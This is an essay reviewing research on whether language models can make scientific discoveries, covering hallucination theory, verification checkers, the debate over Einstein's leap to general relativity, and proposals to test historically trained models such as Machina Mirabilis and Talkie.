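The last assumption suits what Kalai and Vempala call *arbitrary* facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, but not *systematic* facts, which follow from rules. Their example of a systematic fact is that 572 is less than 120,523, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong, even ones missing from its training data. A new theorem is systematic in this sense because it follows from axioms, although its proof may be very hard to find. So the bound doesn't show that models can't discover new mathematics.

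It doesn't make false statements about arbitrary facts inevitable either. A model that only repeated its training data, or always answered "I don't know", would make none, but it would be badly calibrated. Kalai and Vempala expect post-training to reduce false statements but worsen calibration, and they note that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after post-training.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. They also show that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, if its own probabilities were used to classify equal numbers of both. So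 a model that misclassifies 10% of these statements should produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

Models often still guess after post-training because of how people score the tests. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew.

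Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define *innovation* as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that, under the same assumptions about unseen statements, any model that innovates will, with high probability, also produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated, so calibration isn't really the cause. More training data alone will not prevent these falsehoods; a model could avoid them only by never producing anything new.

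Much of the apparent strength of this argument against discovery comes from its definitions. As Das and Srivastava explain, a "fact" in this theory is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. More importantly, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true leaves out the knowledge that scientists use to choose a hypothesis.

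### The frontier of plausible statements

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, change that assumption. They observe that under Kalai and Vempala's version, a model must give unseen truths a probability close to zero, so no method of training could lead to discoveries. But in science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They therefore divide the unseen statements into a *frontier* of plausible candidates and a vast remainder, almost all of it false. Given the training data, each statement on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β.

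If a model's frontier statements are true with an average probability γ, it makes γ / (1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood there:

| Average chance of being true | Discoveries to falsehoods |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 |

This follows from the definition of γ, so no experiment could refute it. But it does show that a model will usually be right if it proposes only safe extensions of existing work and usually wrong if it proposes long shots. The same is true of people. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention Isaac Newton, who discovered the law of gravitation but also spent years on alchemy and on prophecies he thought were hidden in the Bible.

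They then derive two limits on how much probability a model gives to discoveries, which they expect to depend on M, the share of training statements seen once:

discovery ≤ β × (M + C + a small term)

discovery ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (M − C − two small terms)

C is the calibration error, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. The small terms shrink as training data grows and as falsehoods outnumber truths by a wider margin. Kalai and Vempala treated statements seen once as a source of falsehoods, but here those statements also indicate how much truth remains to be found.

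If M = 0.2, C = 0.02, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, and we ignore the small terms, the upper limit is 0.5 × 0.22 = 11% and the lower limit is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.18 ≈ 1.1%. The limits differ by a factor of about ten even when every quantity is known, and the researchers acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice. The upper limit also rises with the calibration error, so it puts little restriction on the models people use, which post-training has pushed far from calibration.

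The theorems still assume that the training data is true and that each document contains one statement. They add the assumption that the model never gives a frontier statement exactly the same probability as a statement from its training data.

### Experiments with materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the main prediction by changing how many training examples were one of a kind. In the first experiment, a model had to work out a material's exact chemical formula from a list of its elements, some target properties and the positions of its atoms, but not which element each atom was. The training materials came from a November 2024 version of a public database. The test materials first appeared in that database by September 2025, after the models' own training data ended.

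The researchers counted sets of elements, not individual formulas. Water (H₂O) and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂), for example, both belong to the set of hydrogen and oxygen. They built training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the examples had a set of elements that occurred only once. Each model trained on 10,000 materials and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning by Claude Opus 5. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the chance of finding the correct formula within 16 attempts was:

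| Examples with a one-of-a-kind set of elements | All information | Without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Discovery rose with the share of one-of-a-kind examples, mostly in the second half of the range. A second model, gemma-3-12b-it, showed the same pattern.

In the second experiment, the models received a DNA sequence of 200 bases and a description of how its activity should change in three types of human cell. They had to name the single edit that would cause the change, including its exact position. A training sequence counted as one of a kind if no other overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. After training on 20,000 examples and then 4,000 with reasoning, both models again found more correct edits when a larger share of the examples were one of a kind.

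Discovery increased with the share of examples seen once even when the number of different combinations of elements stayed the same, so greater variety in the training set can't be the whole explanation. The researchers tested this with training sets of 10,000 materials that always covered 5,000 combinations. In one version, each combination appeared twice. At the other extreme, 4,000 appeared once and the remaining 1,000 appeared six times each. The effect disappeared when the model went over its second set of training examples three or five times, which made its calibration worse.

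The experiments support the predicted direction but barely test the limits. With no one-of-a-kind examples, M is zero, so the upper limit allows discovery only through the calibration error and the small term. The model still found 21.3% of the formulas, but it had already learned a lot of chemistry from its original training data, whose M nobody measured. The theory also describes the probability of a single unprompted statement, while the table counts successes within 16 attempts at a very specific question.

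"Discovery" here means recovering an answer that people had already recorded. The models also had plenty of help. When they were given only the list of elements, their success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. But the scoring is strict, because a different formula that met all the requirements would count as a failure.

When the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training materials, discoveries and false formulas increased together, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, for the later materials, more one-of-a-kind training examples led to more discoveries and fewer false formulas. With every training set, 98% to 99% of the model's proposals for these materials were formulas absent from its training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in the kinds of materials, which takes the test outside the conditions of their theorem. So better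 training can improve the ratio of discoveries to false formulas.

### What a checker changes

When a model proposes nine falsehoods for every discovery, a checker can reject the falsehoods before anyone relies on them. If each proposal has an independent 10% chance of being true, 16 proposals will include at least one true one about 81% of the time. If the checker is perfect, the falsehoods only waste the time it takes to generate and test them. Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't restrict a model combined with a checker, because filtering makes the output very different from a calibrated model's.

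Real checkers make mistakes, and these matter more as the ideas become less likely. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true proposals and 5% of false ones:

| Chance that a proposal is true | True proposals in 1,000 | Share of accepted proposals that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 95% |
| 10% | 100 | 68% |
| 1% | 10 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2% |

A checker that is accurate enough for safe ideas is therefore nearly useless for unlikely ones, which need either a much more accurate checker or a second test of the proposals it accepts. Machine-checked proofs are a favourable case partly because a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a model can try ideas with a very small chance of success. For a new material, somebody may have to make a sample and measure it, which limits how many unlikely ideas a laboratory can test. For a short story, the closest thing to a checker is a reader,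 and the 26 professional writers did not always agree on which expressions were creative.

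## Whether a model can propose a new explanation

A checker can only test the hypotheses somebody gives it. In science, thinking of the right hypothesis is sometimes the hardest part, and several researchers argue that language models can't do it, even if they do everything else well. Their main example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915.

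### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted inferences into three kinds by how they combine a rule, a case and a result. Take a bottle of milk:

- Rule: milk that stands in a warm kitchen overnight turns sour.
- Case: this milk stood in the kitchen overnight.
- Result: this milk is sour.

*Deduction* goes from the rule and the case to the result. Someone who knows that milk left out overnight goes sour, and who leaves a bottle on the table, can predict that the milk will be sour by morning. If the rule and the case are true, the result must be true too. *Induction* goes from cases and results to the rule, as when someone leaves milk out on many nights, finds it sour each morning, and concludes that this always happens. *Abduction* goes from the rule and the result to the case, as when someone who knows the rule tastes sour milk and guesses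 that the bottle stood out all night. The guess may be wrong, because the milk may be old or the fridge broken.

A forgotten bottle, old milk and a broken fridge are known explanations for a sour smell. Bayes' rule describes how to choose among them. Each has a prior probability, and finding the fridge warm would shift the probabilities. But Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses already on the list. In 1857, when leading chemists regarded souring as a purely chemical process, Louis Pasteur proposed that milk sours because microscopic living things grow in it, an explanation that was not on most chemists' lists.

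Models can choose among known explanations. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names of fictitious chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, but not on their conversations. The model could still identify the chatbot it was dealing with in at least one case.

Inventing an explanation is harder to analyse, and calling it "abduction" doesn't explain much. Peirce later described abduction like this: a surprising fact C occurs; if A were true, C would be no surprise; so there is reason to suspect A. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that A already appears in the second step, so this inference can't be how anyone first thinks of A. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) also argues that none of Peirce's three inferences alone explains where new mathematical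 content comes from. Anyone who thinks models can't invent explanations therefore has to identify something that people have and models lack.

### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, answers that people have bodies. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to a friend, Maurice Solovine. An intuitive "jump" leads from experience to a theory's axioms, which are its basic assumptions. Deduction then leads from the axioms to predictions that experience can test. The argument has four premises:

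1. Einstein did not reach general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory left almost no error to correct.
2. He could not have deduced its axioms, because axioms are what deduction starts from.
3. He reached them by abduction, using thought experiments grounded in bodily experience.
4. Language models have no such experience.

Zahavy concludes that language models can't make this kind of jump.

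The most important axiom is the *equivalence principle*, Einstein's conclusion that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. In 1907 he realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Conversely, if a rocket pulls a closed lift through empty space at a steadily increasing speed, the floor catches up with anything the passenger lets go of, so all objects seem to fall at the same rate.

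Einstein took eight more years to turn this into a theory. By 1912 he had realised he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped him with it. The two came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein published the correct version in November 1915.

Zahavy concedes a lot to language models. A current model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might find the mistake that had held up Einstein and Grossmann. It could also notice that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism. Zahavy even counts the plan to pattern a field theory of gravity on electromagnetism as deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also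 accepts that models can match observations to known causes, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. Zahavy's claim is therefore mainly about where ideas such as the equivalence principle come from. It is also limited to the physical sciences, because Zahavy thinks a jump in mathematics may need a different kind of grounding.

### Whether there was an error to correct

Zahavy's first premise is that a program that improves a theory by reducing its errors would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory, which predicted almost everything correctly. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. The guess was sensible because similar reasoning about Uranus had led to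 the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Zahavy expects that a program looking for the simplest summary of the data would also have added a planet.

The anomaly mattered more to Einstein than this account suggests. In December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit. By then, decades of searching had failed to find Vulcan. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that Einstein's theory at the time gave only 18 of the 43 arcseconds, and he later listed this shortfall among his reasons for abandoning the theory. In November 1915 the new equations gave all 43. Einstein therefore had Mercury's orbit as a target, and it helped him reject a wrong theory. But Zahavy is right that the data didn't supply the idea, because nothing about a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds suggests that spacetime is curved.

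Besides the data, a contradiction between theories also showed that something was wrong. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Finding this contradiction required no new observations. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI systems could use such contradictions as an error signal. Zahavy replies, correctly, that finding a contradiction is different from knowing how to resolve it, but the contradiction would still have given a search a starting point.

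The premise also fits language models badly. A language model learns to predict text, and its prediction errors have little to do with how well Newton's laws fit the planets. Whether it looks for a new theory of gravity depends on what someone asks it to do.

### Whether the ideas were already there

The second premise is true by definition, since nobody deduces a theory's axioms within that theory, but the axioms may still follow from other ideas or combine them. Ernst Mach's 1883 criticism of Newton's absolute space encouraged Einstein to look for laws that hold for every observer, including accelerating ones. Bernhard Riemann had already described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854.

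Even the equivalence principle had been visible in the algebra since Newton. Gravity pulls on an object with a force m_g × g, where m_g is its gravitational mass. The object resists acceleration in proportion to its inertial mass, m_i. Its acceleration is therefore

a = (m_g / m_i) × g

If an object's gravitational and inertial masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with acceleration g. In a lift that accelerates upwards at g in empty space, everything also appears to fall with acceleration g, whatever its mass. Zahavy notes that experiments had confirmed the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion. Einstein's new step was to treat this equality as a law of nature instead of a coincidence.

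Someone could notice the match in the algebra without imagining how it would feel to be in the lift. But physicists had known the algebra for two centuries, and none had built a theory of gravity on it. The idea seems to have been improbable but reachable, so it raises the same question about rare ideas as next-token prediction does.

In *Was Einstein Just Autocomplete?*, the physicist Berzanskis argues that the observations, theories and contradictions were already available, and that Einstein stood out by following up implications that others had missed or ignored. Berzanskis also says that Einstein worked almost entirely "inside language". That holds only if "language" includes mathematics and mental pictures, since Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking.

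A model wouldn't have to repeat Einstein's jump to reach the theory, because the same theory can follow from quite different starting points. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a public reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points to Richard Feynman's later derivation. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle of a certain type carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This route wasn't open in 1907, because quantum field theory dates from the late 1920s, and the particle is an assumption too.

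### Whether the jump needs a body

The evidence for the third premise is mostly Einstein's own account of how he thought. Even if that account is accurate, Zahavy's conclusion follows only if such ideas cannot be reached without bodily experience. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, calls this unstated assumption the Embodiment Necessity Thesis and argues that bodily experience is only one source of new hypotheses.

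Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. At high frequencies the units are so large that the available heat can rarely supply one, and the total energy stays finite. No bodily sensation suggests this assumption, so the example works well against Zahavy.

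Balani and Panda are less convincing about Planck's motive. They say that the prediction of infinite energy forced him to act and that the data gave him no reason to, but new measurements in the autumn of 1900 had contradicted the accepted radiation formula. Planck found a formula that fitted them, then spent about two months looking for assumptions that would justify it. He therefore had the kind of error signal that Zahavy says Einstein lacked.

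Balani and Panda also propose that language models lack something else. In their view, a system can invent a new axiom only if it physically loses something by being wrong, and a language model uses no more energy to write a false sentence than a true one. But the same seems to be true of a person who hasn't noticed a mistake, and a program that keeps working until a checker accepts its answer does use more energy when it is wrong. Balani and Panda have not yet tested the proposal.

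Farmer's counterexample involves Claude Fable 5, a language model that can also process images. In July 2026, it received a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion left by a gravitational wave. It was told to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for possible improvements to the theory in the figure. The figure used short line segments with an arrowhead at each end, which look the same after half a turn. The model wrote that the same drawing convention is used in maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. It then proposed that the mathematics of gravitational-wave memory is equivalent to a standard method for mapping that matter.

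Calculations supported the idea. In both fields, the central operation multiplies a pattern on a sphere by

(ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2)

apart from a constant factor, where ℓ measures how fine the pattern is. The product is zero when ℓ is 0 or 1, so neither method can recover the two coarsest kinds of pattern.

Farmer notes that a person supplied the search strategy, that nobody has independently replicated the check, and that the connection may not be new. The model also recognised that two existing structures were the same rather than inventing a new mechanism, and Farmer's account isn't meant to cover such inventions. However, Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may also be an identity of this kind, between gravitational and inertial mass. If so, the example is closer to Einstein's insight than it first appears.

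The fourth premise is becoming less true as developers train models on images, video and simulations. Zahavy doesn't think video is enough, since a video model may show an apple falling only because unsupported apples usually fall in its training data. Zahavy considers interactive *world models* more promising. One example is Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates a simulated environment that a program can act in. A program in a simulated lift could cut the cable and see what happens. Zahavy's conclusion is therefore limited to today's language models.

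### Moving within a structure or creating one

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes a similar claim without mentioning bodies. In *Language models* (2025), he predicts that a model trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power. He thinks it could refine Newtonian calculations and connect existing results creatively, but could not reject absolute time and propose spacetime, because that means creating a new conceptual structure instead of working within an existing one.

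The example has a problem with dates. Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905, and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908, so a model trained on physics up to 1914 would have both ideas in its training data. The prediction needs either an earlier cutoff or a later idea, such as curved spacetime.

Misra's reason is that transformers, the networks behind language models, closely approximate Bayesian inference in controlled experiments. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with a fixed list of hypotheses could never add one, but a language model has no such list. It gives some probability to every text, including "time passes differently for different observers", a sentence of ordinary words. Misra would have to show that a model almost never writes such a sentence with good reasons behind it, or that it can't tell that the idea is worth pursuing. As with Boden's transformational creativity,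 whether the idea counts as a new structure also depends on how one describes the old structure. Some researchers are testing predictions like Misra's on models trained only on old texts.

### Acting on a theory against the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people differ from AI mainly in what they do with beliefs that the data don't yet support. Using the example of heavier-than-air flight, they argue that AI predicts from existing data, whereas people can use a causal theory to run experiments that produce new data.

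In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. Samuel Langley's expensive aircraft crashed on launch that month and again in December, nine days before the Wright brothers flew. Anyone forecasting from the record of powered flight would have given the brothers little chance, but they had a theory about what earlier designs lacked, especially a way for the pilot to control the aircraft. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes, using their theory to decide which data to collect.

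Some evidence was in their favor, though. Birds fly, and Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his death in 1896. More importantly, an attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If an experiment has a 2% chance of success, and success is worth 1,000 times what the experiment costs, its expected value is 20 times the cost. A system that predicts failure could therefore still recommend the experiment. AI systems already contribute to directed experiments. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by a system called Co-Scientist.

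A better version of this argument is about persistence. Shalyt and colleagues think that training teaches models to notice when a field disagrees with them and move back towards the consensus. Einstein, by contrast, worked on relativity for a decade. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a correct but unpopular hypothesis and some discouraging early results, then measuring how long it continues. They would also have to check that it gives up on false hypotheses, to rule out stubbornness.

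### Generating many hypotheses and testing them

Perhaps discovery doesn't need a jump. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes AI systems that could generate many candidate models, such as families of gravitational theories, compare them with data and propose experiments to decide between them. This process is Campbell's blind variation and selective retention on a large scale.

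Einstein's work looks partly like this. He published a theory of static gravitational fields in 1912, a different theory in 1913 and four papers in November 1915, the earlier ones still containing errors. It also shows how much the tests matter, because one mistaken check led him and Grossmann to discard nearly correct equations and delayed them by about two years.

Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that the discovery of general relativity was neither inductive nor deductive. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. As of July 2026, they write, AI had made discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth developing, not to a lack of creativity, since a program can easily produce new ideas by searching a large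 enough space. Leading physicists have an intuition for this, but they rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from.

Suppose, for illustration, that one proposed principle in 10,000 is correct and that each takes a week to develop into a testable prediction. One worker would need about 190 years to develop 10,000 principles, while 10,000 agents working in parallel would need a week. But when correct principles are this rare, computing power can replace good judgement only if the final test hardly ever accepts a false principle.

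Shalyt and colleagues therefore propose a system in which a model would suggest temporary axioms, use algebra software to work out their consequences, and revise the axioms when the consequences contradict the data or each other. This is the reverse of a proof checker, which takes the axioms as fixed and tests whether a conclusion follows.

### What would test the premises

Zahavy's second premise is a matter of logic, and the first and third are claims about history. Experiments can test the fourth premise and the unstated one, that nothing can replace bodily experience. But a model may repeat an explanation it has read. Balani and Panda cite work by Luciano Floridi and others, who argue for this reason that models have only an "abductive appearance". The tests therefore need problems whose answers are not in the training text.

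Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, designed such problems to test one part of the jump: abandoning the obvious answer when the evidence rules it out. In the simplest one, a system has one input, one output and an unknown set of hidden states between them. The obvious answer is a single hidden state. The researchers then add some conditions:

- An operation rearranges the hidden states and changes at least one of them.
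- Doing it twice restores the original arrangement.
- It doesn't move the state that the input leads to.
- There are at most three states.

The only solution is three states, with one fixed and the other two changing places. A single state would give the operation nothing to change, and if there were two, one would have to stay fixed and the other would have nothing to swap with.

On larger problems like this, three commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across fourteen models, the obvious answer appeared only once in 13,300 trials with the conditions, although some models made other mistakes. So models can give up a default answer and add something that the data don't contain. But the researchers supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself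 that gravity and acceleration should be equivalent.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest using artificial worlds with hidden laws, which could test more of the jump to a new explanation. Balani and Panda describe an early benchmark by Sun and Saparov in which models must give the simplest hypothesis that explains some observations in an invented world. Models did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complex ones, even after reinforcement learning.

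Researchers could test whether grounding is necessary by giving the same invented worlds to three otherwise similar models: one trained only on text, one also trained on video, and one able to act in a simulation. If the text-only model regularly found the hidden principle, bodily experience would not be necessary. If it failed, the researchers could search all its proposals for the principle. Finding the principle there would support Shalyt and colleagues' view that the main difficulty is judging ideas. If the principle was missing from many thousands of proposals, and only the model that could act in the simulation produced it, that would be good evidence for Zahavy's view.

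## Tests that withhold the discovery from the model

Invented worlds keep the answer out of a model's training text, but several researchers would rather use real discoveries because invented worlds are much simpler than the world physicists study. However, a current model will explain relativity correctly whether or not it could have come up with the theory itself, so a correct explanation is no evidence that it could have. The most direct way to keep a discovery from a model is to train it only on text written before the discovery.

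### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three other researchers published a formal proposal, the *Einstein Test*. It works like this:

1. The developers of an AI system submit its design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it. The system can train on this collection and return to it during the test. The team checks that nothing else gets in during training.
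3. The team describes the problems that scientists of the time could not solve.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for data that scientists of the period had or could have gathered, the experts supply them. If it designs an experiment that was possible at the time, they carry it out.
5. The run ends when the system announces that it has finished, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It succeeds if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

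The fourth step addresses a complaint about earlier tests by letting a system collect the data its own theory requires, as the Wright brothers did with their wind tunnel. The fifth step requires the system to choose its own answer, so nobody can pick the best of a thousand guesses for it.

The third step is the weak one. The proposers warn that the description must not guide the system towards the solution, but their own example does. For special relativity, they would challenge the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this effect in 1905. It was a prediction of the theory Einstein was about to publish, so asking the system to explain it points the system towards that theory.

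At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of general intelligence in AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Developers would train a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it rediscovers general relativity.

The cutoff year determines which steps the model has to find for itself. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to calculate how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model trained on a complete library up to the end of 1911 would still have to find curved spacetime and the right equations, which took Einstein another four years. But its training text would already contain the equivalence principle, the step that Zahavy thinks is impossible without bodily experience. A test of that step would need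 a library that stops before December 1907.

### A model of physics before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, ran a similar project, *Machina Mirabilis*, with an earlier cutoff. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

The model is small. One version has 3.29 billion parameters, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. It can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly three pages of print, so Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity would not fit. After the first stage of training, Hla filtered anachronisms out of a set of pre-1900 physics texts and trained this version on them for five passes. Hla then fine-tuned it on examples and applied reinforcement learning.

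The filtering matters because the 22 billion tokens used to train Hla's standard base model turned out to include some text from after 1900. Hla therefore trained a second base model on pre-1900 text only. The model card for another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, still describes its 22 billion tokens as pre-1900 text, so it is worth checking which base model was used for any impressive answer.

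For the tests, Hla described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model's best-known answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. 张 writes that this comes close to the idea of light quanta.

It is less close than it sounds. Einstein's proposal in 1905 was that light of frequency ν delivers its energy in units of hν. If an electron needs an energy W to escape from the metal, the fastest electrons leave with

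K = hν − W

For potassium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. Violet light with a wavelength of 400 nanometres comes in units of 3.1 electronvolts, so the fastest electrons escape with about 0.8 electronvolts. Red light at 700 nanometres comes in units of 1.8 electronvolts, so it frees no electrons, however bright it is. These results depend on the link between the size of a unit and the frequency of the light, which "independent pulses" does not include.

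The phrase may not even have been new. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes argued that X-rays consist of a vast number of separate pulses in the ether. A model trained on the physics of that decade could easily have applied Stokes's description of X-rays to light. That would be a sensible and perhaps creative combination of ideas, but a much smaller step than Einstein's. Searching the training text for similar phrases would help settle whether the phrase was new.

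Most of the other answers failed. 张 reports that the model produced plausible language about physics without understanding the reasons behind it, and mostly imitated the phrasing of its historical sources.

The prompts also gave the model a lot of help. For general relativity, Hla supplied the thought experiment about the lift, which Einstein had to invent. It is fair to include experimental results in a prompt, because Einstein could read about experiments too. But the lift is the kind of idea the test was meant to see if the model could produce, and once it was supplied, the model only had to work out what follows from it.

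Reinforcement learning can also give the model hints, though less visibly. Hla trained the *Contradiction* version to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay. This training assumes from the start that the old theory is wrong, which many physicists of 1900 did not accept. The rewards can also convey modern physics if the grader uses it to score answers. A model that gets more points whenever it moves towards quanta can learn to talk about quanta even if its training text contains nothing modern. The *Contradiction* version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better, but we can't tell from such gains how much of the physics came from the old books.

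### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model whose training text ends three decades later. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose this cutoff because works published before 1931 were out of copyright in the United States.

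As a control, they also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. If Talkie fails at something and its twin succeeds, the difference comes from the text and not from the model's size. On standard tests Talkie did worse overall, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

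Some of the remaining gap comes from transcription errors. Software had to convert every page in the old collection from an image to text, and the older programs make many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on careful human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A poor result from Talkie may therefore reflect transcription errors as much as any limit on reasoning.

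Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie and smaller models like it could write computer programs, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. They put a few short Python programs in the prompt as examples, then set a new problem from HumanEval and allowed 100 attempts. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than those trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size.

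All their correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. In one task, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message with a shift cipher and had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse operations. But with 100 attempts and a working program to copy, a lucky edit is also quite possible. It would be more informative to count how often the model changed the right sign and how often it changed something else.

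Even so, Talkie's training text contained no Python programs. Each correct answer combined something it had learned from old books, such as how subtraction undoes addition, with notation it had just been shown. A model that could only continue familiar strings could not have done that, but the programs are much too simple to show whether Talkie could invent a new theory.

Talkie's makers also propose testing it on inventions made after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. These are good choices because they let researchers test the same model on many discoveries of very different difficulty. General relativity would suit a version with an earlier cutoff less well than one might expect, because Einstein wrote his main papers in German and the training text is mostly English.

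Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model in the summer of 2026 that would match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be weak by the standards of late 2026. Even Olmo 3 7B, a small model, learned from almost six trillion tokens in its first stage of training alone. There may not be enough old text to train a model as capable as the ones people use today. Practice on mathematics with an automatic checker could partly make up for the shortage, because correct calculations reveal nothing about later events.

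### How later text gets in

Keeping later text out of a collection this size is very hard. If one token in a million came from after the cutoff, Talkie would have been trained on 260,000 tokens of later text, about two ordinary books, which would be enough to ruin the test if they were about relativity.

Levine and colleagues built a program to find and remove documents containing phrases from later periods, but it missed some. When someone asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, some with the wrong dates. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York, but nobody could have guessed the names of the laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it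 can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Later knowledge can enter by several routes:

- A library catalogue gives a modern document the wrong date.
- An old book comes in a new edition, whose introduction or footnotes mention later events.
- A modern AI system transcribes an old page and fills a gap with something it knows from the present.
- A modern model helps to turn the old one into a chatbot.

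The last route affects the public version of Talkie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and Talkie's makers then trained it on conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a web page, after this process. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that the chat model is therefore less pure than the base model. When asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format, it replied that someone had generated such a drawing in 1860. In this case the model clearly had not learned the term "SVG" and confidently gave a false history.

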